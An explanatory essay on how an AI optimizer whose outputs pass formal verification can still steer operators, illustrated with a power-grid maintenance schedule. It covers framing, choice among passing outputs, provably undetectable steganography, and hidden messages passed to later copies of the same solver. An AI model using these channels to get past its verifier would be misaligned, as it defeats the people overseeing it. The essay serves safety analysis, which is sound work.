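# How a plan or answer that passes formal checks can still influence the people who carry it out

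## Recommendations, formal checks and the people who act on them

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program, design or plan meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers apply it to aircraft controllers and other systems whose failure would do serious harm. Some AI safety researchers want to use it as a filter between a powerful AI system and the world. The AI system may produce any recommendation, but nobody acts on it until a separate, much simpler program has confirmed that it meets the requirement.

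The AI system here is an *optimizer* (or solver), a program that searches for the output that scores best on a given objective. The *specification* formally states the conditions an acceptable output must meet. The *verifier* is the trusted program that checks outputs against the specification, and a *passing output* is one that the verifier accepts. The *operators* are the people who read, approve or carry out the optimizer's recommendations.

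An output that passes its checks has the properties that the specification names, or there is at least good reason to think it does. The specification leaves the output's other properties open, and people respond to those too. For example, a crew notices which job comes first, and a manager notices whether an explanation sounds confident. An optimizer may therefore keep some influence over its operators even when every check works as intended. The remaining questions are how much influence it keeps and what designers can do about it.

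### A maintenance schedule for a power grid

Suppose a grid company has 20 maintenance jobs to do. Some involve the oil in old transformers and others involve worn insulation. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) lists both among the common precursors of transformer failure. Most jobs take a piece of equipment out of service for a while, so their order matters. A solver, whose objective is to keep the total cost of the work low, proposes a schedule with a start time for each job. The schedule comes with a short explanation in ordinary language.

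The verifier checks that every job meets its deadline, that the crew never exceeds its permitted hours, and that the grid stays safe at each stage with whatever equipment is still running. Grid safety is the hard part. Dalrymple gives two sample requirements, a minimum voltage and a minimum number of minutes of backup power, which engineers would turn into equations. If the schedule passes, a control-room operator approves it, and a crew reads the explanation and carries out the work. The verifier examines only the schedule, so only the people who read the explanation check it.

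Grid companies have practical reasons to want a check of this kind. According to Dalrymple, their operators cannot see exactly how close the system is to a blackout, so they keep extra fossil-fuel plants running, and Britain's National Grid spends over £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand. Better software could cut that cost, but companies are wary of it. The industry has not yet adopted one technique, in which many devices learn to coordinate with each other, because it lacks safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

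### The guaranteed-safe architecture

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines the general form of this arrangement. It calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee for it.

The world model is a mathematical description of what would happen if people or machines acted on a given output. Checking deadlines and crew hours takes very little modelling, since the verifier can nearly read them off the schedule. Checking grid safety takes a lot, because whether the voltage holds on Tuesday evening depends on the network, the demand and the weather, and the verifier needs a model of all three. A vague model can still support a guarantee. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, gives the example of a model that predicts only that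 a temperature will be below 50 degrees. If the temperature does stay below 50, and the plan is safe for every value in that range, the guarantee holds.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, no specification at all, to level 7, which encodes everything humans might want in all contexts. Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties sit at level 3. The maintenance example is at about that level, and so is most of what engineers can write today. A level 7 specification would by definition cover manipulation of the crew, but a level 3 specification for a grid covers it only if somebody thought to write it in.

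Verifiers also vary in strength. The strongest confirm a proof that the output satisfies the specification, or an upper bound on the true probability of failure. Weaker ones give an estimate that becomes reliable only as computing time grows. The approach is attractive because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to do it. The company therefore has to trust the checker, the specification and the model, but does not need to understand or trust the solver.

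Every guarantee holds only relative to the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much errors in the model weaken it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe over n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each maintenance job is one step and ε is one in a thousand, a plan of 20 jobs should be safe with probability at least 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. The calculation assumes that ε holds for the plan the solver actually picks. That assumption is reasonable for the weather, which does not react to schedules, but less reasonable for the crew, who read the schedule and its explanation before they do anything.

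The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed Safeguarded AI, a programme built on this architecture, with £59 million. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) described a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits, and gave grid balancing as one example. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI systems for this and broadened its toolkit for modelling and proof instead. It did so because, as Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he had come to expect general frontier models to gain many of the needed abilities anyway. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), its new director, Nora Ammann, judged timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely and put cybersecurity first. The programme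 page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million and no second funding call for cyber-physical applications such as grids.

The programme's longer-term scope still includes tools like the one in the maintenance example. Ammann calls them certified decision support, meaning planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees that others can check against a formal model. The possible uses she lists include energy dispatch, transmission planning and project scheduling.

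### Separating the plan from its execution

Dalrymple and colleagues write that the AI system in this architecture does not interact with the world "directly" (the quotation marks are theirs), because the verifier must approve any output first. A system that only writes plans can still influence the people who carry them out, even if those people can always decline.

That does not follow. A machine usually executes a plan, but a human could do it instead, as LaValle notes in the section *Execution* of his planning textbook. Either way, something has to carry the plan out. In the maintenance example, the schedule affects the grid through the operators, much as a control signal moves a robot arm through a motor. A schedule that made no difference to what the crew did would be worthless. The company wants the solver to influence the crew, but only in the ways it asked for.

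Unlike motors, operators can refuse to carry out a schedule. This protects against a schedule that looks wrong, but much less against one that looks fine and has passed a formal check. The check itself probably makes operators more likely to approve the schedule, since certificates are partly meant to reassure people.

A serious objection is that searching for plans that would score well *if carried out* differs from searching for plans that would score well *once people have read them*. Under the first criterion, the reader's reaction doesn't affect the score. Such a planner might even print a plan whose first step is "mislead the operator", and the operator would read it and stop. Only the second criterion makes the search favour wording for its effect on the reader. This distinction matters a great deal to whether a real scheduling program would steer anybody, but it concerns what the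 optimizer searches for. The output can influence the crew under either criterion.

The room for influence also grows as plans get harder to understand. In informal notes on a planning tool, Eli imagines one that explains its plans in very simple terms, writes whole textbooks on fields the AI has invented, and points out the consequences most likely to upset the user. These features are helpful, but they also leave the user dependent on the tool for nearly everything they know about the plan. Eli concedes that an AI optimizing against its user would have ample opportunities for deception. It is a big assumption that the AI would be doing this, but a user that dependent on the tool would have trouble telling whether it was.

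### People inside the world model

The architecture can partly address this by including people in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that many world models will have to cover human behaviour, but they doubt that a model of a person can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest that the model list a set of things each person might do, without probabilities, instead of predicting what the person will do. The verifier must then confirm that the specification holds for every action in the set.

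Suppose the model allows for the crew starting any job up to two hours late. If the schedule keeps the grid safe under every such delay, then an explanation that leads the crew to delay a job by up to that long cannot endanger the grid. Showing this requires no theory of how persuasion works.

This approach has two limits. First, the set of behaviours has to be small enough for some schedule to pass. A crew that might do anything could black out the region under any schedule, so the modeller has to leave out most of what people can do. The guarantee does not cover an output that leads the crew to do something the modeller left out. Second, the definition only requires the world model to cover future effects *relevant to the safety specification*. Whether the crew comes to trust the solver more than its own supervisor has no obvious bearing on deadlines, hours or voltage, so the modeller has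 no duty to include it, and the verifier will pass a schedule that changes it.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names electrical grids as a good application of the approach because the science is solid. It describes the approach as less suited to problems that depend on individual people's actions in ways that don't average out over large numbers. The maintenance example fits both descriptions, because the physics of the grid is well understood and the crew is a handful of individuals. The paper defends the approach for use with AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly, partly because they might be able to model and exploit human psychology. The influence of such systems on individual people matters a good deal, and it is the part of the problem the method handles least well.

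### Side channels in an output

A *side channel* here is any way an output affects people or systems other than through the property that the verifier checked. For the maintenance schedule, the verifier checked that every job gets done before its deadline. The schedule also determines which district has the thinnest safety margin in the first week, how many nights the crew spends away from home, and what the operators come to believe about the state of their equipment. Many of these side-channel effects will be harmless, and some are unavoidable, because any schedule has to put some district first.

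Computer security uses the same term in a narrower, more physical sense. For example, an attacker might learn a secret key by timing a device's calculations or measuring how much power it draws. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have hacked some verified systems by compromising physical properties of the hardware, and they discuss chips and sensors that would come with their own proofs. An unguarded network connection is a similar problem, since it would let the AI system act without going through the verifier.

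Engineers can in principle close all of those routes by isolating and shielding the machine, but side channels in the output would remain. The schedule passes the designers' check and reaches the crew through the one route they left open on purpose, so shielding does not change its effect on the crew.

### Hidden messages, choices and framing

An output that passes formal checks can still influence the person who receives it through a hidden message, through the choice of that output over others that would also pass, or through framing. These differ in what the recipient must know or do for the influence to work.

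*Steganography* is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that only a reader who knows the code can recover it. A maintenance schedule could in principle carry such a message, perhaps to another AI system that later processes the file, but the message would have no effect on a crew without the code. *Information Theory and Cryptography*, part of the research agenda of the UK's AI Security Institute, includes whether AI models can hide information in their outputs among the questions that theory might help settle.

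A solver's choice among passing outputs can affect what happens even if a fully automatic crew carries it out without reading the explanation. Suppose two schedules pass and cost the same, but one takes the northern substation out of service in the first week and the other does so in the last. If a storm arrives in the first week, the solver's choice will have determined which district was exposed. That choice need not reflect any intention, since the solver has to output something and its tie-breaking rule may be an accident of programming.

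Framing covers the wording, order, emphasis and selection of facts in a recommendation. It influences people through the plain meaning of what they read, with no code involved. For example, the crew might read that the schedule brings forward an overdue transformer repair, or instead that it postpones an inspection on the southern line. Both statements can be true of the same schedule, but a crew that reads only the second may well take more care around the southern line or complain to the control room.

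People who discuss the problem do not always distinguish between an answer's framing, a message hidden in it, and the choice of the answer itself. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses one objection under the heading of steganography, but the objection as worded is about an AI smuggling dangerous *effects* into a verified solution, which requires neither a hidden message nor an accomplice to read it. The difference affects which remedies work. Deleting the explanation would remove most of the framing but leave the choice of schedule unchanged. Finding and destroying the code would block a hidden message, but the northern substation would still go out of service in the week the solver picked. The paper's reply, a proof that only one solution is acceptable, addresses the choice itself, while designs that reward an AI system only for answers nobody reads address its incentive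 to influence the reader.

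## The choice that remains among outputs that pass

The two schedules that differed over the northern substation both passed, so the solver had to pick one. A real specification usually leaves far more than two candidates. Counting them gives an upper limit on what a solver can achieve by choosing among them.

### Counting the passing outputs

Let S be the set of all passing outputs, and |S| the number of outputs in it. One choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information. Two such choices distinguish four options and three distinguish eight, so the solver's choice of an output from S conveys at most log₂|S| bits. A secret code shared with the reader does not raise this limit, because a reader who receives one output from S can tell apart at most |S| cases.

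In the maintenance example, 20 jobs can be done in 20! (20 × 19 × … × 1) orders, which is about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, or 61 bits. Suppose only one order in a thousand meets the deadlines, respects the crew's hours and keeps the grid safe. Each bit stands for a halving of the options, so these checks remove only about 10 bits. About 2.4 quadrillion orders still pass, and the choice among them carries about 51 bits, enough to spell a ten-letter word.

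The limit applies to one output at a time. If the company asks for a new schedule every month, the solver chooses again each time, and a year of schedules could carry about 610 bits. A solver that may also decline to answer, or decide when to answer, has options that S does not include. These hardly matter next to 51 bits, but they would matter if S contained only two or three outputs. The count also covers only the order of the jobs, while the schedule in the example includes a start time for each job and a written explanation, and both give the solver more to choose from.

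### Schedules that differ only on paper

Suppose the schedule gives start times to the minute, but the crew begins each job at about nine in the evening. If each of the 20 start times can take any of 16 values without changing what the crew does, the start times add 20 × 4 = 80 bits. That is more than the order of the jobs contributes, but these bits don't affect which equipment is out of service on which night.

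Two outputs are *behaviourally equivalent* if carrying them out leads to the same events. If the outputs in S fall into m groups of equivalent outputs, the solver can exert at most log₂ m bits of influence through the work, which is 51 bits in this example. The solver can still use the full 131 bits to send a coded message to somebody who reads the file, unless the designers require one agreed version of each schedule.

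In power scheduling, two generators with the same costs and operating limits can swap schedules without changing the total cost. With five such generators on five different schedules, the same plan has 5! = 120 versions, which adds about 7 bits of choice. *Exploiting Identical Generators in Unit Commitment* gives conditions for merging identical generators into a single unit, so that the solver spends less time on duplicates.

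Whether two plans are equivalent depends on which differences count. If the identical generators belong to different companies, swapping them leaves the grid unchanged but may move income from one owner to the other. Programmers often speed up a solver with rules that discard some of the equally good solutions. Demeulemeester, Goossens and colleagues (2023) warn in *Fair integer programming under dichotomous and cardinal preferences* that some of these rules discard solutions that score the same on the objective but treat the people involved differently. A company that wants to count its behavioural groups must therefore decide which differences matter, and this is close to the problem of writing the specification.

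### How tolerance widens the choice

The company could insist on the cheapest schedule that passes, but proving that no cheaper one exists can take longer than the time available. Companies therefore tend to accept a schedule that is nearly the cheapest. Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren, in *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, report that PJM, an American grid operator, let its solver run until it hit a time limit or came within a set margin of the optimum. *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024) mentions margins of 0.1% and 0.001%.

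Suppose the verifier accepts any schedule that meets the hard requirements and costs at most a fraction ε more than the cheapest. Raising ε can only add schedules to S. To use made-up numbers, if five schedules tie for the lowest cost and four million come within 1% of it, raising ε from 0 to 1% widens the choice from about 2 bits to about 22.

The number of near-optimal solutions varies widely between real problems. *DiversiTree* (Ahanor, Medal and Trapp, 2022) examines a railway timetabling problem with 181 solutions within 1% of the optimum (7.5 bits) and 6,264 within 3% (12.6 bits). It also lists 27 standard test problems. The fewest solutions within 1% of the optimum for any of these was 15, and 14 of the problems had more than 10,000.

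In *Compact Representation of Near-Optimal Integer Programming Solutions*, Serra and Hooker (2017) counted both optimal and near-optimal solutions. One of their problems had a single optimal solution and 85,401 within the tolerance, and another had 2 optimal solutions and 67,250 within it. They set the tolerance as an amount of cost instead of a percentage and made it larger than a user would normally want. Their counts therefore show how much the number of choices can grow, but we can learn little from them about a 1% margin.

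Accepting solutions slightly worse than optimal sometimes adds no further options. Serra and Hooker count 2,106 exactly optimal solutions to the test problem stein27, and Ahanor and colleagues find the same number within 1% of the optimum. The solver therefore has about 11 bits of choice on that problem even if the user accepts only optimal solutions.

Accepting a good-enough plan instead of requiring the best one leaves more room for steering. A solver that must return the single cheapest schedule has no choice left, but one that may stop within 1% of the lowest cost could have millions of schedules to choose from. Milder optimization doesn't cause steering by itself, and a random choice from the larger set would favour nobody. But if anything other than chance affects the choice, it has more schedules to act on. Milder optimization may still be safer where the danger comes from pursuing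 a flawed objective too hard.

### Steering with nothing hidden

Suppose two of the company's control-room operators know how to restart the network after a total blackout, and each must attend a different one of the 20 jobs in person. The crew does two jobs a night for ten nights. In a random order, one operator's job is equally likely to share its night with any of the other 19 jobs, so both operators are away together in 1 in 19 orders. In 1 in 190 orders, this happens on a particular night, such as the night of a major storm. Nobody wrote a requirement about who stays in the control room, so the verifier passes these schedules too.

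The order of the jobs could also make a supplier indispensable. If the schedule puts all the transformer repairs early in the month, when only one supplier has the parts in stock, the company fits that supplier's parts everywhere and may depend on it for spares for decades. If the repairs come later, several suppliers can compete. Both schedules meet the deadlines at nearly the same cost. Neither schedule contains code or false statements, and the operator can read every line before approving one.

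Let q be the fraction of passing schedules that have such a consequence. A random pick from S then has it with probability q. Suppose instead that the solver draws k passing schedules at random and returns one with the consequence if it finds any. Each draw misses with probability 1 − q, and all k draws miss with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so the solver succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. A solver that can choose any schedule in S always succeeds, as long as at least one has the consequence.

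The table applies this to a consequence with q = 0.001 and to the two operators' absence on a particular night. It assumes that the absence is as common among the passing schedules as among all orders.

| How the solver picks | Bits of choice | Probability if q = 0.001 | Probability if q = 1/190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Best of 4 candidates | 2 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Best of 1,024 candidates | 10 | 64% | 99.5% |
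| Free choice | up to 51 | 100% | 100% |

Choosing among k candidates takes log₂ k bits and can make a given consequence at most k times as likely. Two bits can therefore make a rare consequence up to four times as likely, which still leaves it rare. Ten bits can make a one-in-a-thousand consequence more likely than not. Choosing among all 2.4 quadrillion passing orders takes about 51 bits, and a solver with that much choice could aim for several such consequences at once. If five one-in-a-thousand consequences are independent, about two of the orders should have all five.

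The calculation assumes that the solver can recognise which candidates have the consequence. A program with no information about which operators can restart the network can select for their absence only through something correlated with it. The formula measures how much a solver could do with the choice, but a particular solver may have neither the information nor a reason to use it.

### Near-equivalent plans in practice

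Electricity markets offer good evidence that plans with almost the same score can have very different effects on people. Every day, grid operators decide which generators to run in each hour to meet demand at the lowest cost, which is called the *unit commitment* problem. Sioshansi and colleagues used data on 276 generating units in New England's market to compute the optimal schedule and eleven others that cost between 0.53% and 1.82% more. Each of the eleven gave between 109 and 141 units a different surplus, which is what a unit earns minus the costs stated in its offer. Some units that stood idle in the optimal schedule ran at a loss in others.

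A smaller gap in cost did not reliably mean fewer changes. The schedule that affected the most units, 141, cost 1.21% more than the optimum, while the most expensive schedule, at 1.82% above the optimum, affected 128. According to Sioshansi and colleagues, payments can shift significantly even when the solver stops within a tiny fraction of a percent of the optimum. In another case study based on the New England system, Sioshansi and Tignor found that peaking plants, which run mainly when demand is high, are especially exposed to these differences.

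Sioshansi and colleagues produced the eleven schedules by adjusting a technical setting that controls how quickly the algorithm's steps shrink, and nobody in these studies was trying to favour a particular generator. Their results therefore aren't evidence of a solver steering anyone, but they show that nearly equivalent plans often have consequences that the checks don't cover. Anyone who could choose among the eleven would have had real power over the owners' incomes, at an extra cost of less than 2%.

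*Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* describes the choice of schedule as random, which is fair in that nobody makes it on purpose, but ordinary solvers do not choose by lottery. Demeulemeester and colleagues give the example of a school with three free places and five applicants, two of whom are twins who will only attend together. The objective is to fill all three places, and there are four ways to do it. The school can admit the twins and any one of the other three children, or it can admit those three and leave out the twins. A suitable lottery would give every child a 60% chance of a place. On their default settings, the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX always left out the twins, whatever order the researchers entered the applicants in.

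Three of the four optimal solutions admit the twins, so a random pick would admit them with probability 0.75, but these solvers never pick one of those three. A company that wants the low probabilities in the first row of the table has to deliberately randomize the pick, which is harder than it sounds.

In kidney exchange, a program matches patients with other patients' donors, and many matchings achieve the same maximum number of transplants. Demeulemeester and colleagues tested several ways of choosing among these matchings, including shuffling the order in which they entered the patients into the solver. With shuffling, in almost all of the largest test cases (70 patient-donor pairs), the patient with the worst odds had less than 5% of the chance of a transplant that the best possible lottery would guarantee to everyone.

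### Adding the missing requirements

A better specification can prevent a known consequence, so an engineer could blame all of these examples on poor specifications. Once the company knows that two operators might be away together, it can write a rule against it, and the verifier will reject every schedule that breaks the rule. But to prevent steering in general, the company would have to think of each important consequence in advance, express it formally, and have a model that predicts it. The added rules would also have to leave the solver little else of importance to choose.

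Many consequences are easy to express as rules once somebody has thought of them. If the staff roster is available as data, the rule about the two operators takes one line. The company can also cap the share of parts from any one supplier, or limit how many nights each worker spends away from home.

A method from Demeulemeester and colleagues can show which of these consequences vary among optimal solutions. They take a solution in which, say, a patient receives a kidney, add a constraint that this patient does not, and solve again. If the best achievable score stays the same, the patient's treatment depended on which optimal solution the solver returned. Checking n people this way takes at most n + 1 runs, and the method also works for near-optimal solutions. A grid company could do the same for any yes-or-no consequence that it can write as a constraint.

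Changing the rules has helped in electricity markets too. Many grid operators make extra payments to generators whose income does not cover their stated costs. Sioshansi and colleagues found that these payments reduce, but do not eliminate, the differences in what generators earn under different near-optimal schedules. *Pricing in Day-Ahead Electricity Markets with Near-Optimal Unit Commitment* (Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, 2018) links the absence of wealth transfers between such schedules to weaker incentives for strategic bidding. These remedies address a problem that researchers had already found by comparing finished schedules.

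Thinking of the consequences in advance is much harder. Malaguti, Monaci and Paronuzzi (2026), in *Computing diverse solutions to optimization problems*, observe that people often discover extra constraints and preferences only when they inspect candidate solutions. Ahanor and colleagues likewise describe a manager who looks at a proposed plan and notices that it breaks a rule nobody had put in the model. For the railway timetable, they suggest that a reviewer might consider crew shortages, the behaviour of new equipment and delays that spread from one train to the next. Such oversights occur in ordinary planning, with no adversary involved.

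Both papers recommend showing the manager several good plans that differ from one another. This gives people a real chance to catch what the specification missed, but that chance depends on who puts the list together. Ahanor and colleagues asked an existing method for ten timetables and got only six distinct ones, with 68 of the 77 yes-or-no decisions the same in all ten. Their own method gave ten distinct timetables, with 23 decisions the same in all ten.

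A list also gives the solver more to choose. A manager's choice of one timetable out of ten carries about 3 bits, whereas the solver's choice of which ten of the 6,264 to show carries up to 104 bits. The company could leave the solver much less freedom by demanding the most varied list possible, but Malaguti and colleagues prove that finding such a list can be computationally hard even when each single plan is trivial to find.

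Even a company that foresaw many consequences would leave the solver with most of its choice. A rule against something that happens in one passing schedule in a thousand still allows the other 999, so in the maintenance example it reduces the choice by about 0.001 bits out of 51. A hundred such rules would prevent a hundred specific harms, which may be well worth the effort, but would still leave about 51 bits for consequences that nobody listed. Only rules that reject most of the remaining schedules substantially reduce the choice, and those rules are the most likely to reject plans the company would have been happy with.

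The consequences that are hardest to specify depend on how people react. A rule can limit how many parts come from one supplier, but whether that supplier becomes indispensable also depends on whether its competitors stay in business and whether managers are willing to switch. A rule can keep one of the two experienced operators in the control room, but it cannot make a junior colleague ask that operator for help. If a schedule gives the crew several easy weeks in a row, they may stop questioning later ones. Adding the crew's possible reactions to the world model helps only with those the modeller thought to include.

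People also react to the rules themselves. Sioshansi and colleagues note that generator owners who know how much depends on the solver's choice may misstate their costs to influence that choice, and critics of the original British Electricity Pool complained that generators manipulated their offers. If owners misstate their costs, the verifier can correctly confirm that a schedule is within 1% of the cheapest at the submitted costs, even when it is much further from the cheapest at their actual costs.

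## Hidden messages in valid outputs

A solver could use its 131 bits of choice to send a message to a person or program that receives the maintenance schedule, if the two share a secret code. Cryptographers have studied such messages since the 1980s and have shown that a well-made code can hide them from anyone who has only the output to inspect.

### The prisoners' problem

In 1984 Gustavus Simmons described a scenario in which the police are about to lock two accomplices in separate cells. The warden will let them exchange messages through his agents only if he can read everything. He hopes to fool them with a forged message. The accomplices want to plan an escape, so they need messages that look innocent to the warden but still carry the plan.

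If prisoners only encrypted their messages, the warden would see that they had something to hide. In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn distinguish cryptography, which hides the content of a secret message, from steganography, which hides its existence. They describe Second World War postal censors who crossed out long strings of digits and sometimes deleted harmless-looking sentences at random in case they carried a code.

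The idea came from arms control. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) discusses systems for verifying a nuclear test ban, in which a host decrypts each message to confirm that it contains only what the host expected. If two different encrypted versions both decrypt to the expected message, the sender's choice between them gives an informed receiver one extra bit. The host's check is accurate but doesn't detect that bit. The verifier in the maintenance example has the same problem, since it checks whether a schedule is acceptable, not why the solver sent that one instead of another.

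### What makes a message undetectable

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's problem as a statistical test. The warden knows how the prisoners' system works and how likely an innocent sender would be to write each possible message. He lacks only the key that the prisoners share. When he sees a message, he must decide whether it comes from P_C, the probability distribution of innocent messages, or from P_S, the distribution of messages that hide something. Cachin measures the difference between the two by their relative entropy:

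D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σₓ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The relative entropy is zero when the distributions are identical. A code is ε-secure if its relative entropy is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

The value of ε limits how reliably the warden can detect hidden messages. If he never accuses an innocent prisoner, he misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε), which is 93% for ε = 0.1. If the prisoners send 100 independent messages that each contribute 0.1 to the relative entropy, the best test can reduce his chance of missing the code to roughly 2⁻¹⁰, or one in a thousand. Seeing more messages doesn't help him detect a perfectly secure code.

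One of Cachin's examples resembles the maintenance schedule. A prisoner has a set of images that look identical to the eye, and she always sends a random one, whether or not she is hiding anything. Her choice can carry a message to somebody with the key, but the warden sees only the random choice he expected. Schedules whose start times differ by a few minutes are like these images, provided that an innocent solver would also pick the minutes at random.

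The definition depends on which messages count as innocent. Cachin points out that encrypted bits are perfectly hidden among random bits, but no warden would let prisoners send each other random bits.

Cachin's warden also has unlimited computing power, which a real one does not. Hopper and colleagues give a definition for a warden with limited time. He may look at as many innocent messages as he likes. He then gets access to a second source, which is either the prisoners' encoder or another supply of innocent messages, and he may even choose the secrets that the encoder has to hide. He outputs 1 if he thinks the source is the encoder. His advantage is

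Adv(W) = |Pr[W outputs 1, given the encoder] − Pr[W outputs 1, given innocent messages]|

A warden who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. The code is secure if every warden with a feasible running time has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every constant c as the key length k grows.

Hopper and colleagues prove that codes meeting this definition exist if and only if one-way functions exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. A practical method for detecting every hidden message would therefore undermine ordinary encryption.

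The proof has two conditions. Innocent messages must be unpredictable enough that no single message block has a probability of one half or more. The sender must also be able to draw fresh innocent samples on demand, which Hopper and colleagues call the weakest point of all their constructions. A human can't produce truly independent samples, and a real warden would take advantage of that. An AI system can probably meet this second condition more easily, since it can generate as many candidate outputs as its computing power allows.

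### How much an undetectable message can carry

The capacity of an undetectable code depends on how unpredictable the innocent outputs are. The *entropy* H(C) measures this in bits:

H(C) = Σₓ P_C(x) log₂ [1 / P_C(x)]

Let E be the hidden message, K the key and S the output that carries the message. The key is independent of the message, and the receiver must be able to recover E from S and K. For any given key, then, different messages need different outputs, so the message cannot contain more information than the output does. If the code is perfectly secure, S also has the same distribution as an innocent output. Together these give

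H(E) ≤ H(S) = H(C)

A sender can nearly reach this limit. Cachin shows that a code can hide up to about nH bits in a series of n independent innocent messages, each of entropy H, and leave as small a statistical trace as the sender wants if the series is long enough.

If an innocent solver would pick uniformly among the 2.4 quadrillion passing orders, the order of the jobs has an entropy of 51 bits, the same limit that counting gave. But if an innocent solver would return one default order 99% of the time and otherwise pick at random from a million others, the entropy is only about 0.28 bits. A dishonest solver could then send little more than 3 bits a year in monthly schedules without being noticed, because it would have to return the default order nearly every time.

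Ordinary solvers are closer to the second case. Gurobi and CPLEX, for example, always left out the twins in the school admissions problem. An engineer with a trusted copy of the solver could rerun it on the same data and notice any difference. Nobody knows the normal behaviour of a new AI system, so the engineer could not make this comparison, and only the number of outputs that pass the checks would limit how much information a hidden message could carry.

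No test, whether run by a person or a program, can detect a message hidden with a perfectly secure code, because the test gives the same results on innocent outputs as on outputs that hide something. The warden can still destroy the message without finding it. Hopper and colleagues note that a warden free to replace each message with a fresh innocent one would wipe out anything hidden in it, so their results on tamper-resistant codes assume limits on the changes he can make.

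### Proofs, designs and schedules

Formal proofs can carry hidden messages even though a program checks every line. The checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones, but not that the proof needs it. A solver can add unnecessary lemmas, arrange independent lemmas in any order, or choose between two valid arguments for the same claim. If a solver can include or omit an unnecessary lemma at 30 places in a proof, those choices alone can encode 30 bits. A clean-up program can delete a lemma that nothing else uses, but the solver could make an extra lemma look necessary by rewriting the main argument to use it.

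Engineering designs have even more irrelevant detail. If a bracket has 50 dimensions that can each take any of eight values without weakening it, the drawing can carry a 150-bit hidden message. Dalrymple concedes that a malicious system could hide harmful messages in such details and still prove that its design meets the specification, though he expects complexity penalties to make this less likely.

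A stricter specification removes these bits only if it covers the irrelevant details. Engineers usually have no reason to specify those details, since any value would do. That also means the company would lose little by fixing them arbitrarily, whereas fixing the order of the jobs could cost it money.

### Who could decode the message

A hidden message can affect an operator without the key only indirectly, through some other recipient that decodes it and acts on it.

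The company might load the schedule into its dispatch software, give it to an AI assistant that answers the crew's questions, or archive it with thousands of others that a developer later uses to train a new solver. Ordinary dispatch software can't decode a hidden message unless someone has added a decoder, but an AI assistant might have learned the code, particularly if the same developer trained it and the solver together. The damage a message could do depends on what its recipient controls, so a program that can open circuit breakers is a more dangerous recipient than one that files reports.

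Hidden messages are especially easy to send to a later copy of the same solver, because both copies can derive the same key from what they have in common. Suppose the company erases the solver's memory every month but gives it last month's schedule as a starting point. The solver could hide a message of up to 131 bits in each schedule for its later copy to read. Over a year, twelve such messages would total about 1,570 bits, or roughly 200 characters of text.

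A sender and recipient do not always need to agree on a secret beforehand. Hopper and colleagues note that their approach also works with public-key encryption, in which a recipient publishes one key for encoding and keeps another for decoding. A human accomplice could publish an encoding key, but the solver would have to come across it and have a reason to use it.

### Whether the verifier could read it too

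If a code relies on obscurity alone, the company should be able to read whatever the recipient can, because both have the same file. The company could employ a reader clever enough to work out the code from the schedule, or run a program of its own if the recipient is a program.

Trying to decode a schedule to find a hidden message fails when the solver and the recipient share a key. Suppose the key is a random string as long as the message, and the solver uses it only once. For every possible message of that length, some key would make the schedule decode to it. If the company tried every key, it would get every possible message, with no way to tell which one the solver sent. With a shorter key, only one candidate might make sense, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

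The company has an advantage if the recipient runs on the company's computers, because the company then holds the key too. The key may be somewhere among billions of numerical weights where nobody can find it, but the company can still learn something by giving the recipient the schedule and watching what the recipient does.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) build a detection method on this idea in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They are mainly concerned with large language models that might hide information in their written reasoning. The classical definitions are hard to apply there because the warden needs a sample of innocent text for comparison, and to collect one he would already have to know which texts hide nothing.

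The method compares a *receiver*, which may know the code, with a *sentinel*, a trusted system of similar ability that does not know it. An auditor chooses a task with known correct answers, such as predicting a decision or recovering a password, and a measure of success, such as accuracy. Both readers attempt the task without the message Z and then with it.

The *usable information* in Z for a reader is the improvement that Z makes possible. If U is the best expected score that the reader can achieve, and X is everything else the auditor provides, then

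I(Z) = U(with X and Z) − U(with X alone)

This differs from the amount of information in the message. A text in French may be full of facts, but its usable information is zero for somebody who reads only English. The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's:

Δ(Z) = I_receiver(Z) − I_sentinel(Z)

Suppose the receiver's accuracy rises from 50% to 90% when it reads the message, while the sentinel's rises from 50% to 60%. The usable information is 40 percentage points for the receiver and 10 for the sentinel, so the gap is 30 points. Dividing by the receiver's 40 points gives a normalised gap of 0.75, so the sentinel gained three quarters less from the message than the receiver did.

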